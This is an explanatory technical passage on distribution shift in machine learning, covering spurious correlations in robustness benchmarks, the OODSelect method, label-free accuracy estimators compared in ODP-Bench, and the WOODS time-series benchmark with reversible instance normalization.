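With the weaker link, both models that use the ground lose accuracy but still beat the one that ignores it. A training method that made a model ignore the ground would therefore appear to fail this test. Ignoring the ground becomes the best of the three choices only when m falls below about 0.24, and the model with the highest ID accuracy then does worst. Salaudeen and Chiou's group call a benchmark misspecified if it is meant to test robustness to spurious correlations but contains only shifts like the one with m = 0.5.

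Testing a model at a new hospital may not reveal that it relies on a misleading cue, because the cue may be just as common there. Stanford HAI's *Better Benchmarks for Safety-Critical AI Applications* (2025) describes a model that was supposed to recognize a collapsed lung on X-rays but instead detected chest tubes, which doctors insert after diagnosis. Suppose that 80 of 100 patients with a collapsed lung already have a tube, both at the training hospitals and at a new one. A model that relies on tubes finds 80 cases in each place, while a model that relies on the lungs' appearance finds, say, 75. If they produce equally few false positives, the first model has higher accuracy on both ID and OOD data, even though it misses all 20 patients who have not yet been diagnosed.

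Colored MNIST meets the condition because one of its domains reverses the link between colour and label. *Target Conditioned Representation Independence (TCRI); From Domain-Invariant to Domain-General Representations* (2022) reports that standard methods still failed in that domain after the addition of another where colour matches the label 70% of the time. Adding a domain with a mostly reversed link instead brought accuracies across domains much closer together, so the test is demanding only when the training data contain no such reversal.

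Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues found accuracy on the line in most of the leading datasets they examined, and they count those datasets as misspecified. PACS, VLCS and Terra Incognita would fail by this standard, since Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues found correlations of 0.81, 0.95 and 0.89 between ID and OOD accuracy. For better tests, Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues recommend looking for natural interventions such as a pandemic, which can abruptly change the conditions that produce the data.

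This argument could explain why IRM and similar methods so rarely beat ERM. A method can't gain much by ignoring a feature that remains useful in the test data. Averaging over several datasets hides exceptions, such as IRM's lead on Colored MNIST under test-domain selection. Stanford HAI reports that the researchers warn against it for this reason.

However, a benchmark that shows no linear relationship between accuracy on familiar and shifted data doesn't necessarily test spurious correlations. On CIFAR-10, the covariance of Gaussian noise weakens the correlation between the two accuracies, and on Camelyon17, similar patches may contribute to the spread. Choosing benchmarks only for their low correlation could favor noisy tests over well-designed ones.

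### Opposite trends in one test set

Even when accuracy on familiar data has a strong positive correlation with accuracy on a shifted test set, models that do better on familiar data can do worse on some of the shifted pictures. In an invented example, 80% of the shifted pictures show animals by day and 20% show them at night.

| Model | ID accuracy | Day pictures | Night pictures | All shifted pictures |
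|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 70% | 50% | 60% | 52% |
| B | 80% | 65% | 50% | 62% |
| C | 90% | 80% | 40% | 72% |

The overall score and ID accuracy both rise by ten points from each model to the next, while accuracy at night falls by ten. Someone who looked only at the last column would choose model C for a night camera, even though it is the least accurate at night.

Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues wrote OODSelect to find such groups without knowing beforehand what defines them. They first trained between 710 and 4,200 models per dataset and recorded which shifted examples each model classified correctly. Let sⱼ be 1 if the selection includes example j and 0 if it doesn't, and let S be the desired number of examples. The method solves

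minimize over s: corr(acc_ID, acc_OOD(s)) + λ · (S − Σ sⱼ)²

Here corr is the Pearson correlation across models, computed from probit-transformed accuracies, and acc_OOD(s) is accuracy on the selected examples. The second term, with weight λ, keeps the selection close to the desired size. There are too many possible subsets to try them all, so the method lets sⱼ take values between 0 and 1 and adjusts them step by step. The models and their ID accuracies stay the same.

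For each dataset, the table shows the largest subset the researchers tried that had a correlation of −0.3 or lower. The last column gives Spearman's rank correlation, which uses only the order of the models and is less sensitive to a few extreme ones.

| Shifted test set | Correlation, full set | Size of subset | Correlation, subset | Rank correlation, subset |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chest X-rays from a new hospital | 0.85 | 55,000 (77%) | −0.46 | −0.32 |
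| CivilComments, online comments | 0.98 | 25,000 (47%) | −0.96 | −0.73 |
| Camelyon, hospital 5 | 0.80 | 60,000 (41%) | −0.62 | +0.28 |
| VLCS | 0.95 | 800 (30%) | −0.33 | −0.43 |
| Camelyon, hospital 4 | 0.99 | 35,000 (27%) | −0.54 | −0.28 |
| Terra Incognita | 0.89 | 1,500 (25%) | −0.40 | −0.54 |
| PACS sketches | 0.81 | 250 (6%) | −0.30 | +0.35 |

Smaller subsets can have much stronger negative correlations, such as −0.99 for 10,000 chest X-rays. The results differ greatly between datasets. Only the chest X-rays have a subset that makes up more than half of the test set, and the effect is small on PACS. Salaudeen and colleagues say their conclusions don't change with rank correlation, but the sign does change for PACS and hospital 5. A few unusual models probably account for the negative result in those two subsets.

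The correlations on the full Camelyon sets are high, whereas Miller and colleagues found no clear linear relationship on that dataset. The studies apparently tested different hospitals, since the two in these experiments have 129,838 and 146,722 patches and the official WILDS test hospital has 85,054. Accuracy may be easier to predict at some hospitals than at others.

### Checks on the selected subsets

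A search over thousands of examples could find a subset that fits only the particular models used in the search. Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues therefore used 60% of the models for the search and 20% to choose its settings, and computed the reported correlations on the remaining 20%. The negative trends also appeared in these held-out models. A random split can still put closely related models, such as a ResNet-50 and a ResNet-152, in different groups. The researchers also repeated the experiment with separate families of networks, and on the chest X-rays the correlation became weaker but remained negative.

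Random subsets kept the full set's positive correlation between accuracy on familiar data and accuracy under shift. On the examples that most models got wrong, the correlation was usually near zero, so picking difficult examples doesn't reproduce the result. The correlation was also often positive on the images least like the training data, as measured by CLIP.

The trend didn't hold for vision-language models used without further training. Their accuracy on the subsets rose with their ID accuracy, with correlations of at least 0.62. These models hadn't been fitted to each benchmark's ID data, so they had no particular reason to learn its shortcuts. But they may have seen both parts of these public datasets during pretraining, and the researchers don't treat the result as evidence of robustness.

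The checks make it likely that the subsets reflect something real in the data, but they don't show that spurious correlations are the cause. In Terra Incognita, the method tended to select partly hidden bobcats and infrared pictures and to leave out centered animals in daylight, which is consistent with visual shortcuts. Among the chest X-rays, certain pleural conditions (which affect the lining of the lungs) were modestly more common in the subset (68%) than in the full set (61%). The researchers also asked AI models to describe what the selected pictures had in common, but the answers were unreliable.

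The X-ray collections were labelled under different guidelines, which could produce the same pattern. If the new hospital labels borderline cases differently, a model that has learned the old guidelines better will make more mistakes on those cases. This would be concept shift, even if the model used only the lungs to make its predictions. Ruling out the hardest examples doesn't rule out this explanation, because models may disagree about borderline cases and so get them wrong less often than the hardest ones.

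A correlation also doesn't measure how much accuracy changes. If accuracy on a subset fell steadily from 71% to 70% across models as ID accuracy rose from 60% to 90%, the correlation would be close to −1, but the model with the highest ID accuracy would be only one point worse on the subset than the model with the lowest. Salaudeen and colleagues claim in their published abstract that the positive correlation "can be" an artifact of aggregation, which is more defensible than the "often" in their preprint.

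### Wrong labels and a reversed line

The whole line can slope downwards even without a search for subsets. In *Accuracy on the wrong line*, Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2024) trained networks on Colored MNIST until they reproduced every training label, including the wrong ones. In the shifted test set, the labels were correct and the link between colour and label was weaker. OOD accuracy rose with ID accuracy when few training labels were wrong, but fell as ID accuracy rose when many were wrong.

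They found the same on a version of FMoW in which the region of the world was a clue to the class during training. They added label noise with a probability of 0.5 and fine-tuned more than 400 networks. Among those that learned all the noisy labels, higher ID accuracy went with lower OOD accuracy. Without the noise, the correlation was positive, so the spurious regional clue alone wasn't enough to reverse it in these experiments. The correlation was also positive, though weaker, when the labels were noisy but the networks hadn't learned all of them, for example because training stopped early.

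A network can learn a wrong label only by memorizing details that have nothing to do with the class. These details cause little harm ID, but a shift may change many of them at once. Sanyal and colleagues prove this for a linear classifier whose relevant features stay the same. Under their conditions, the probability that the shift makes it misclassify an example that it had correctly assigned to the positive class is at least 1 − e^(−Γ), where

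Γ = k · (τγ − C/k)² / (2σ²M²)

In this bound, k is the number of irrelevant features the classifier uses, and τ and M are the lower and upper bounds on their weights. γ measures how strongly the average shift opposes those weights, σ is the shift's random variation, and C is the classifier's highest score for any example. With τ = M = 0.1, γ = 0.5 and σ = C = 1, the probability of error is at least 12% for 25 irrelevant features, at least 71% for 40 and over 99.9% for 100.

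In the linear simulations, larger training sets always raised ID accuracy, but with noisy labels they lowered OOD accuracy because there were more wrong labels to memorize. The FMoW experiment used far more label noise than one would expect in a carefully labelled dataset, so it shows that a reversal is possible but gives little evidence of how often one happens. Still, it gives engineers a practical reason to stop training before the network has learned every doubtful label.

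### Common shifts and worst cases

A benchmark of common shifts measures something different from a worst-case test. A biologist who sets up another camera in the same region will probably get a similar mixture of easy and difficult pictures. If so, Terra Incognita's correlation of 0.89 is a good reason to choose the model with the highest ID accuracy. On this view, a link that still helps at the new site isn't spurious for the biologist's purposes. A benchmark can be useful for this decision even if it shows accuracy on the line.

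The same average is a poor guide when some errors do more harm than others. The X-ray model that relies on chest tubes would pass a test at every hospital where doctors treat patients in the usual order, but still fail undiagnosed patients. Salaudeen and colleagues make a similar point about social bias. If occupation and gender are linked in both the training and test data, a model that relies on that link may score well overall and still do badly for people who don't fit the pattern.

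The OODSelect paper recommends reporting accuracy on large OODSelect subsets alongside the usual average. A subset defined by a known medical condition would be more useful to a hospital, since staff can recognize which patients belong to it. A subset chosen using existing networks' errors may also lose its meaning when models change, just as ImageNet-A depends on the ResNet-50 used to filter it. The positive correlations for vision-language models suggest this may already be happening.

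## ODP-Bench and the estimation of accuracy without labels

A hospital can't count a new tumour detector's mistakes without labels for its own images. Fitting the linear trend between in-distribution (ID) and out-of-distribution (OOD) accuracy also takes labelled images from the new setting, so researchers have tried to estimate accuracy from the unlabelled images. *ODP-Bench* (Yu, Li and colleagues, 2025) compared ten such estimators on 29 shifted datasets. Several worked well on corrupted images, but most failed on groups of images that contradict a spurious correlation, and some ranked models on those groups in almost the reverse order of their accuracy.

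### Average and thresholded confidence

A classifier gives every class a probability, and its confidence c(x) on an image x is the highest of these probabilities. The simplest estimate of accuracy on m new images is the average confidence:

estimated accuracy = (1/m) · Σ c(xⱼ)

A variant called difference of confidences (DOC) starts from the model's ID accuracy and subtracts the drop in average confidence between the ID images and the new ones.

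Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2022), in *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance*, proposed average thresholded confidence (ATC). It first uses labelled ID validation images to find a threshold t for which

share of validation images with c(x) < t = share of validation images classified wrongly

and then applies the same threshold to the new images:

estimated accuracy = share of new images with c(x) ≥ t

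In this invented example, a classifier classifies eight of ten validation images correctly. The table lists its confidence on those ten images and on ten unlabelled images from a new site, with each set sorted from highest to lowest.

| Validation confidence | Validation answer | Confidence at new site | Above 0.70? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | right | 0.98 | yes |
| 0.97 | right | 0.96 | yes |
| 0.95 | right | 0.91 | yes |
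| 0.93 | wrong | 0.88 | yes |
| 0.90 | right | 0.79 | yes |
| 0.86 | right | 0.72 | yes |
| 0.81 | right | 0.68 | no |
| 0.74 | right | 0.61 | no |
| 0.66 | wrong | 0.52 | no |
| 0.55 | right | 0.45 | no |

Two validation answers are wrong, so two validation confidences must lie below the threshold. Any value between 0.66 and 0.74 works, such as 0.70. Six of the ten new images have a confidence above 0.70, so ATC estimates an accuracy of 60%. The average confidence is 75% at the new site and was 83.6% on the validation images, so DOC subtracts the 8.6-point difference from the validation accuracy of 80% and estimates 71.4%.

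The threshold doesn't separate right answers from wrong ones, because the wrong answer at 0.93 lies above it and the right answer at 0.55 lies below it. These two cancel out in the count, and ATC's estimate is correct only if such cases also cancel out on the new images.

### Calibration under growing shift

Average confidence is a good estimate only if the model is calibrated, which means that about 80% of the answers given with 80% confidence are right, and likewise at other levels. The usual measure of miscalibration is the expected calibration error (ECE). It sorts N predictions into bins B₁, B₂ and so on by confidence and averages the gap between accuracy and confidence:

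ECE = Σₛ (|Bₛ|/N) · |acc(Bₛ) − conf(Bₛ)|

Suppose a model makes 60 predictions with 90% confidence and gets 80% of them right, and makes 40 with 60% confidence and gets 50% of them right. Confidence exceeds accuracy by ten points in both groups, so the ECE is 0.10. The average confidence is 78%, ten points above the true accuracy of 68%.

The 2019 paper *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?*, by Ovadia, Nado and colleagues, measured how calibration changes as a shift grows. It tested networks trained on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet on 16 types of image corruption at five intensities. Accuracy and calibration both got worse as the intensity rose, whichever method produced the confidences. One popular method, temperature scaling, divides the network's raw scores by a single number chosen on ID validation data. Its confidences were well calibrated on uncorrupted images and under mild shifts, but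 its ECE rose considerably under strong shifts.

Ensembles, which average the predictions of several separately trained networks, performed best under distribution shift. Most of the benefit came from the first five networks, and doubling the number of filters in a single network didn't reproduce it. These results are for networks from 2019, but they show why good calibration on familiar images is weak evidence of good calibration on corrupted ones.

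ATC needs a threshold that still works on the new images, but it doesn't need calibrated confidences there. The table shows the mean absolute error of the accuracy estimates from Garg and colleagues, in percentage points. All methods used temperature scaling, and ATC used negative entropy, which depends on all the class probabilities, instead of the highest probability.

| Shift | Average confidence | DOC | ATC |
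|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, natural shifts | 6.0 | 5.8 | 0.8 |
| ImageNet, corruptions | 8.5 | 7.9 | 4.9 |
| FMoW, satellite images | 12.8 | 4.5 | 2.7 |
| Living-17, unfamiliar kinds of animal | 26.1 | 25.7 | 11.4 |
| Nonliving-26, unfamiliar kinds of object | 29.9 | 29.3 | 18.3 |

In the last two rows, the classes are broad and the test images show subtypes missing from training. For example, a model might learn "dog" from some breeds and be tested on others. ATC was still the best of the three methods, but an estimate that is off by 18 points is of little use for deciding whether to rely on a model.

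Garg and colleagues also studied a simple mathematical case in which one feature determines the label and another is spuriously correlated with it. If only the strength of the spurious correlation changes, ATC remains accurate. If the range of the feature that determines the label shrinks, so that its most clear-cut values disappear, ATC can overestimate accuracy because fewer low-confidence correct predictions are left to balance the high-confidence wrong ones.

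### Agreement between models

Two networks agree on an image if they predict the same class, right or wrong, so measuring agreement takes no labels. *Agreement-on-the-Line* (Baek, Jiang and colleagues, 2022) plotted the agreement of many pairs of networks on ID images against their agreement on shifted images. Wherever ID and shifted accuracy were linearly related, ID and shifted agreement were too, with almost the same slope and intercept. On Camelyon17 and iWildCam, where the accuracy trend was weak, the agreement trend was also weak.

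Their simpler estimator, ALine-S, takes three steps. One computes the agreement of every pair of networks on both sets of images, fits the line

Φ⁻¹(agreement_OOD) = a · Φ⁻¹(agreement_ID) + b

and then inserts a network's ID accuracy in place of its ID agreement. For CIFAR-10 images with added fog, the fitted values were a = 0.870 and b = −0.239. A network with 95% ID accuracy should therefore score about 88.3% in fog. The line fitted to the true accuracies gives 87.4%, so the estimate is less than a point off.

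A refined version, ALine-D, also uses how often the network in question agrees with each of the others on the shifted images. For networks h and h′, it assumes that

average of Φ⁻¹(acc_OOD) = Φ⁻¹(agreement_OOD) + a · [average of Φ⁻¹(acc_ID) − Φ⁻¹(agreement_ID)]

where both averages are over h and h′. Every pair gives one such equation, and with at least three networks one can solve for the unknown OOD accuracies by least squares. The table again gives the average error in percentage points.

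| Shifted data | ALine-S | ALine-D | ATC | Average confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 with fog | 1.8 | 1.5 | 1.8 | 4.5 |
| FMoW | 1.4 | 1.3 | 1.5 | 2.9 |
| Camelyon17 | 8.3 | 5.5 | 11.9 | 13.3 |
| iWildCam | 6.0 | 5.0 | 12.1 | 4.5 |

Baek and colleagues write that ALine-D outperforms earlier methods even where accuracy doesn't follow a line. That is true on Camelyon17, but on iWildCam average confidence did slightly better. The main advantage of their approach is that an engineer can see from unlabelled images whether agreement follows a line, and distrust the estimate if it doesn't.

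This warning relies on a regularity that researchers have observed but not explained. It holds for neural networks, but for other classifiers, such as random forests, the agreement line doesn't match the accuracy line. It could also fail if all the networks have learned the same spurious cue, because they would agree on wrong answers. The method needs several models, although saved versions of one network from different stages of training worked almost as well as separate networks.

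### Distance between training and test features

Another approach is to measure how far the new images are from the training images and to convert that distance into an accuracy. Deng and Zheng (2020), in *Are Labels Always Necessary for Classifier Accuracy Evaluation?*, took the features from the classifier's second-to-last layer and computed their mean μ and covariance Σ for both sets of images. They then calculated the Fréchet distance, on which the FID comparison of LAION-C with web images is also based:

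FD = ‖μ_train − μ_test‖² + Tr( Σ_train + Σ_test − 2(Σ_train · Σ_test)^½ )

Tr, the trace, is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. Yu and colleagues point out in their 2024 survey that the formula assumes the features are Gaussian.

A distance isn't yet an accuracy, so Deng and Zheng needed examples of shifts with known accuracy. They made them from labelled images by replacing the background and applying random changes such as rotation or a different brightness. This gave 3,000 altered test sets of handwritten digits and 1,600 of ordinary photographs. Across these sets, the rank correlation between distance and accuracy was about −0.91, and a fitted line served as the estimator:

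estimated accuracy = w₀ + w₁ · FD

The line was less dependable on real datasets. On SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers, it predicted an accuracy of 26.3%, and the true accuracy was 25.5%. On USPS, a set of handwritten digits from the postal service, it predicted 50.1% against a true accuracy of 64.1%. On photographs from the Caltech collection, it predicted 79.8% against a true accuracy of 93.4%. Counting the answers with more than 70% confidence gave 93.3% for Caltech but did badly on the digits, with 10.1% for SVHN.

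The distance also doesn't show whether a change matters for the task. New backgrounds can move the features a long way without changing any answers, while a small change in the features can make a model confuse two similar species. *Predicting with Confidence on Unseen Distributions* (2021) reports that ImageNet-A, a collection of images that ResNet-50 misclassified, is hard for label-free estimators in general.

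### Ten estimators on 29 datasets

Earlier comparisons differed in their models, datasets and metrics, and mostly tested models trained on ImageNet or CIFAR-10. ODP-Bench provides 1,444 trained models and 29 shifted test sets, all but two of which contain images. The test sets include corruptions, rebuilt test sets, changes of style and background, new camera sites and hospitals, later years, and subpopulation shifts. For the subpopulation shifts, the test set contains only the group on which models usually do worst, such as waterbirds on land.

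Yu, Li and colleagues measure success by Spearman's rank correlation between an estimator's scores and the true accuracies. If dᵢ is the difference between model i's rank by score and its rank by accuracy, and there are n models without ties, then

ρ = 1 − 6 · Σ dᵢ² / (n(n² − 1))

ODP-Bench uses a correlation because many estimators produce only a score, not a percentage. It favors rank correlation (ρ) over R² because a few unusual models can inflate R². In one case R² was 0.91 but ρ was only 0.48. But ρ doesn't show how large the errors are. An estimate that is 20 points too high for every model has a perfect ρ of 1. It would help an engineer choose between models but not decide whether any of them is good enough. Garg and Baek report average errors, which do help with that decision, so their results aren't interchangeable with rank correlations.

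The table shows ρ for DOC and the four estimators that did best overall. Neighbourhood invariance (NI) measures how often a model gives the same prediction for altered copies of an image. COTT compares the predicted class probabilities with the true labels of the validation set and counts the predictions that are hard to match to those labels.

| Test set | Shift | ATC | DOC | NI | Agreement | COTT |
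|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10-C | Corruption | 0.95 | 0.88 | 0.82 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| ImageNet-C | Corruption | 0.93 | 0.56 | 0.79 | 0.93 | 0.84 |
| ImageNetV2 | Rebuilt test set | 0.99 | 0.96 | 0.85 | 1.00 | 0.99 |
| NICO++ | Background | 0.97 | 0.74 | 0.93 | 0.93 | 0.97 |
| PACS | Style | 0.71 | 0.66 | 0.83 | 0.91 | 0.64 |
| DomainNet | Style | 0.84 | 0.34 | 0.24 | 0.43 | 0.87 |
| Terra Incognita | Camera site | 0.37 | 0.28 | 0.36 | 0.42 | −0.06 |
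| Camelyon17 | Hospital | 0.30 | −0.51 | −0.51 | −0.64 | 0.67 |
| Waterbirds | Subpopulation | 0.22 | 0.83 | −0.19 | 0.47 | −0.88 |
| CelebA | Subpopulation | 0.39 | 0.37 | 0.03 | 0.16 | −0.83 |
| CheXpert, chest X-rays | Subpopulation | 0.05 | −0.75 | −0.79 | −0.53 | −0.85 |

Yu, Li and colleagues conclude that most estimators do well on synthetic corruptions but generally fail on natural shifts. The table supports a narrower conclusion, since all five of its estimators also did well on the natural shifts in ImageNetV2 and NICO++. The researchers suggest that NICO++ is easy because its new backgrounds change the images but hardly change the link between image and label. Corruptions aren't always easy. On ImageNet-C, where the benchmark uses only the strongest of the five severities, only four of the ten estimators had a ρ above 0.7, the researchers' threshold for an effective estimator.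 None reached that threshold on Terra Incognita or iWildCam.

The averages in the paper also understate how well the estimators did on easy datasets. One of the ten estimators, MDE, has a strong negative correlation on most of these datasets, probably because its score falls as accuracy rises. Including it lowers the average for CIFAR-10-C from 0.92 to 0.75.

The failures on subpopulation shifts may come from confident errors. A network that links blond hair with women, for example, will often classify a blond man as not blond with high confidence, so any estimator based on confidence will treat his picture as easy to classify. To check this, the researchers applied five estimators to each class of PACS separately. These test sets also have a single label each, but they lack a strong spurious correlation. The average ρ was between 0.64 and 0.79 for every class, so a single label is not enough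 to make these five estimators fail.

COTT wasn't among the five, and the single label probably is the problem for that method. COTT assumes that the mix of labels stays about the same, but every bird in the Waterbirds test set is a waterbird. A model that misclassifies many of them as landbirds predicts a mix closer to the validation set's, so it gets a better score. That would explain a correlation as low as −0.88.

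The exact values for these datasets are uncertain. Each has only 30 models, which combine two architectures, three kinds of pretraining and five random seeds, so they amount to six groups of five similar models. The CelebA test set has 180 images, which gives each measured accuracy a standard error of up to 3.7 points.

Pretraining also affected the estimators. ATC, NI and COTT ranked models on PACS better if the models started from CLIP than from networks trained on ImageNet's labels, while agreement worked best with models that started from the ImageNet networks. Agreement doesn't seem to require good calibration. It ranked models better on RxRx1, a set of microscope images of cells, than on ImageNet-R (0.98 compared with 0.93), even though the models were much worse calibrated on RxRx1.

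### Two sets of labels for the same images

Better estimators can't fully solve this problem, because a classifier's accuracy can differ between two situations that produce exactly the same unlabelled images. Suppose a classifier diagnoses a lung disease whenever an X-ray shows a shadow. Suppose also that half the patients in the training hospital are ill, and that a shadow appears in 90% of the ill patients and 40% of the healthy ones. The classifier is then right 75% of the time.

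At a new hospital, 500 of 1,000 X-rays show a shadow, compared with 650 of 1,000 before. This could be covariate shift, in which shadows are less common but just as informative, or label shift, in which only 20% of the patients are ill.

| X-rays at the new hospital | Number | Correct under covariate shift | Correct under label shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shadow, classified as ill | 500 | 346 | 180 |
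| No shadow, classified as healthy | 500 | 429 | 480 |
| All | 1,000 | 775 | 660 |

The classifier's accuracy is 77.5% in one case and 66% in the other. An estimator without labels receives the same X-rays and predictions in both cases, so it must give the same estimate, which is wrong in at least one of them.

Garg and colleagues prove more generally that, when the classifier can be any function of the images, its accuracy on new data is identifiable only if the assumptions about the shift, together with the training distribution and the new images, determine P(Y|X) uniquely. Collecting more images doesn't help, because they provide more information about the inputs but not about which labels belong to them, as *The Label Complexity of Useful Class-Conditional Prediction Sets under Distribution Shift* (2026) explains for a related problem. Theoretical guarantees for learning with unlabelled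 test data have the same limit. Some depend on how compatible the training and test labels are, which generally can't be estimated without test labels, as *Multiaccuracy as an Error Benchmark for Learning with Distribution Shift* (2026) notes.

Every estimator therefore adds an assumption. If P(Y|X) is known to be unchanged, one can use importance weighting, which counts each labelled ID example in proportion to how much more common such inputs have become. In the X-ray example, this gives the correct 77.5% under covariate shift. The other methods rely on different assumptions:

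| Estimator | What must hold on the new images |
|---|---|
| Importance weighting | P(Y\|X) is unchanged, and the training data cover all the new kinds of input |
| Average confidence | Confidence matches accuracy on average |
| DOC | Accuracy falls by as many points as confidence |
| ATC | The share of answers above the old threshold still equals accuracy |
| Agreement | Accuracy and agreement follow the same line |
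| Feature distance | Distance lowers accuracy as much as it did in the artificial shifts |
| COTT | The mix of labels stays about the same |

Some of these assumptions are reasonable in a particular application. For radar detectors, *Label-Free Performance Estimation of Deep Learning Based Radar Detectors in Time-Varying Environments* (2026) found that an estimator using the training data's label mix as a fixed reference was less sensitive than average confidence to changes in the predicted labels. Most of its errors were below ten points. But in practice several changes often happen at once, such as when a hospital gets different patients and a faulty scanner. *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (2026) notes that most research on such estimators has made strong assumptions about the source of the change.

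Labelling a small random sample of the new images avoids all these assumptions. With 200 labelled images, the standard error of the measured accuracy is at most about 3.5 percentage points, far less than ATC's average error on unfamiliar kinds of object. Label-free estimates are most useful when even 200 labels are too expensive, or for deciding which of many sites to check first.

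## WOODS and forecasters trained on one dataset

Forecasts can be checked without manual labeling once the predicted hour or day has passed, whereas a hospital may never get labels for most of its images. The difficulty in forecasting is instead that the future may not resemble the past the model learned from. For forecasters trained on a single dataset, simply rescaling each input has been the most effective remedy in published comparisons. Methods that look for relationships shared by all domains have helped much less, as was the case with images.

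### What makes a forecasting test different

A forecaster uses the last L values of a series (the lookback window) to predict the next H values (the horizon). Inputs and targets come from the same series, so a target in one example can be an input in a later one. A series of 1,000 hourly traffic counts yields 1,000 − 96 − 24 + 1 = 881 examples with a lookback of 96 hours and a horizon of 24, but neighbouring examples share almost all their values. Thousands of test examples may therefore cover only one summer or one Christmas, just as thousands of tumour patches may come from only ten slides.

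The test period has to come after the training period. If researchers shuffled the windows as they do images, a training window could contain the values the model has to predict in a test window. Keeping the order avoids this leak, but it also means almost every forecasting test includes some shift.

The level, spread and pattern of a time series can all change. For example, average traffic on a road may double (level), the difference in traffic between busy and quiet hours may grow (spread), or the evening peak may come an hour earlier (pattern). Such a change can even happen within a single example, between the lookback window and the horizon, which is not possible with a photograph and its label.

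### Source domains and time domains in WOODS

*WOODS* (Gagnon-Audet, Ahuja and colleagues, 2023) defines domains for time series in two ways. With source domains, a whole series belongs to one domain, such as the machine that recorded a sleeper's brain waves. With time domains, a single series passes through several domains, such as the months and holidays in a year of electricity demand.

Two versions of Colored MNIST show the difference between source domains and time domains. Each example is a video of four coloured digits, and the model has to predict whether the sum of each digit and the one before it is odd or even. In the version with source domains, the link between colour and label stays the same throughout a video but differs between videos. In the version with time domains, the strength of the link changes during the video in the same way for every video, from 90% at the second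 digit to 80% at the third and 10% at the fourth.

WOODS is mostly a classification benchmark. Nine of its ten datasets are classification tasks, including the recognition of sleep stages, words in Argentinian Sign Language and activities recorded by phones and watches. Only one, AusElec, is a forecasting task. (The abstract of the 2022 preprint mentions eight datasets, but its text describes ten. The published paper and the project's website, WOODS's *Benchmarks for Out-of-Distribution Generalization in Time Series*, also give ten.)

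To apply image methods to series, Gagnon-Audet and colleagues changed how they compute each domain's loss. Let Sₑ be the labelled time steps of a series that belong to domain e. The loss in that domain is

Rₑ(f) = average over all series of (1/|Sₑ|) · Σ over t in Sₑ of ℓ(f(X₁:ₜ), Yₜ)

where X₁:ₜ is everything the model has received up to time t. With source domains, a series counts towards one domain's loss only. With time domains, it contributes to several, so one year of demand enters the losses for January, for February and for holidays. Methods such as invariant risk minimization (IRM) and group distributionally robust optimization (group DRO) can then use these losses as they do for images. VREx, another method in the comparison, adds a penalty on the variance of the losses between domains. IB-ERM penalizes the variance of the network's internal features within each domain.

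The results resemble those of DomainBed, whose search procedure WOODS adopts. On the five real classification datasets with held-out sources, ERM averaged 66.4% under training-domain validation, IB-ERM 67.6%, group DRO 64.5% and IRM 62.6%. Accuracy fell most on sign language, where ERM recognized 53.4% of the words of new signers, compared with 86.6% when the training data included all the signers. On the three synthetic datasets, every method scored about 10% under training-domain validation, while IRM reached 54.1% under test-domain validation.

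For datasets with held-out sources, WOODS uses the same kind of mixed model as WILDS for its in-distribution reference. The choice of reference matters in one of the synthetic datasets, which imitates Colored MNIST with signal frequencies instead of digits and colours. ERM scores about 85% on familiar signals and 10% on shifted ones, a gap of 75 points. At most 65 of those points are recoverable, because the dependable frequency predicts only 75% of the labels.

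### Electricity demand on ordinary days and holidays

AusElec contains 13 years of half-hourly electricity demand from five Australian states. A small transformer receives seven days of demand, some older values and the date, and forecasts the next day. The dataset has 13 time domains, 12 for the months and one for seven public holidays together. All of them occur in training, so this is a subpopulation shift, like the regions in FMoW. A model is judged on the domain where it does worst.

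The metric is the root mean squared error (RMSE). The table gives the average error across domains and the error on the worst domain, first for models selected by their average validation error and then for models selected by their validation error on the worst domain.

| Method | Average, selected by average | Worst, selected by average | Average, selected by worst | Worst, selected by worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|
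| ERM | 232 | 397 | 247 | 404 |
| VREx | 238 | 415 | 247 | 409 |
| Group DRO | 237 | 409 | 253 | 424 |
| IB-ERM | 232 | 394 | 236 | 391 |
| ERM without balanced domains | 228 | 410 | 235 | 396 |

Group DRO is designed to reduce the worst domain's loss, but its worst-domain error was higher than ERM's under both selection rules. Standard errors are as high as 13, so none of these differences is clear. Balancing the domains, so that rare holidays count as much as whole months, reduced ERM's worst-domain error under one selection rule and raised it under the other. IRM is missing because Gagnon-Audet and colleagues couldn't adapt it to forecasting without changing it substantially.

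The gap between 232 and about 400 is much larger than any difference between methods, but it isn't all due to shift. The researchers acknowledge that some days may be harder to forecast for any model. Like MSE, RMSE also depends on the scale of the series, so it tends to be higher in months of heavy air conditioning.

AusElec also doesn't test a forecaster on a source it has never seen. The researchers apparently tried to fill this gap with an eleventh dataset, Pedestrian, described in their notes on the peer review, *WOODS things to change / correct*. ERM's RMSE on Pedestrian was 204 on held-out sources and 99 when those sources were in the training data. The published paper still reports ten datasets, so these numbers are best treated as preliminary.

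### Reversible instance normalization

Kim and colleagues introduced reversible instance normalization (RevIN) in 2021 to deal with changes in level and spread. It rescales each lookback window by that window's own mean and standard deviation, passes the result to the forecaster and converts the forecast back to the original scale. For a window with values x₁ to x_L, the steps are

μ = (1/L) · Σ xᵢ and σ² = (1/L) · Σ (xᵢ − μ)²

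x̃ᵢ = γ · (xᵢ − μ) / √(σ² + ε) + β

ŷ = √(σ² + ε) · (ỹ − β) / γ + μ

Here ỹ is the forecaster's output and ŷ is the final forecast. The small constant ε prevents division by zero, and γ and β are learned numbers that are the same for every window.

Suppose a road carries 90 vehicles every morning and 110 every evening, and traffic later doubles. With γ = 1, β = 0 and a negligible ε, RevIN works as follows.

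| Step | Training period | After traffic doubles |
|---|---|---|
| Lookback window | 90, 110, 90, 110 | 180, 220, 180, 220 |
| Mean and standard deviation | 100 and 10 | 200 and 20 |
| Rescaled window | −1, 1, −1, 1 | −1, 1, −1, 1 |
| Forecaster's output | −1 | −1 |
| Final forecast | 90 | 180 |

Without RevIN, the forecaster might have learned the rule "200 minus the last count", which is always right in training. After traffic doubles, this rule predicts 200 − 220 = −20 vehicles. The rule "repeat the second-to-last count" would still predict correctly, but both rules have zero training error, so ERM could select either. RevIN removes the difference between them because both predict −1 on the rescaled values.

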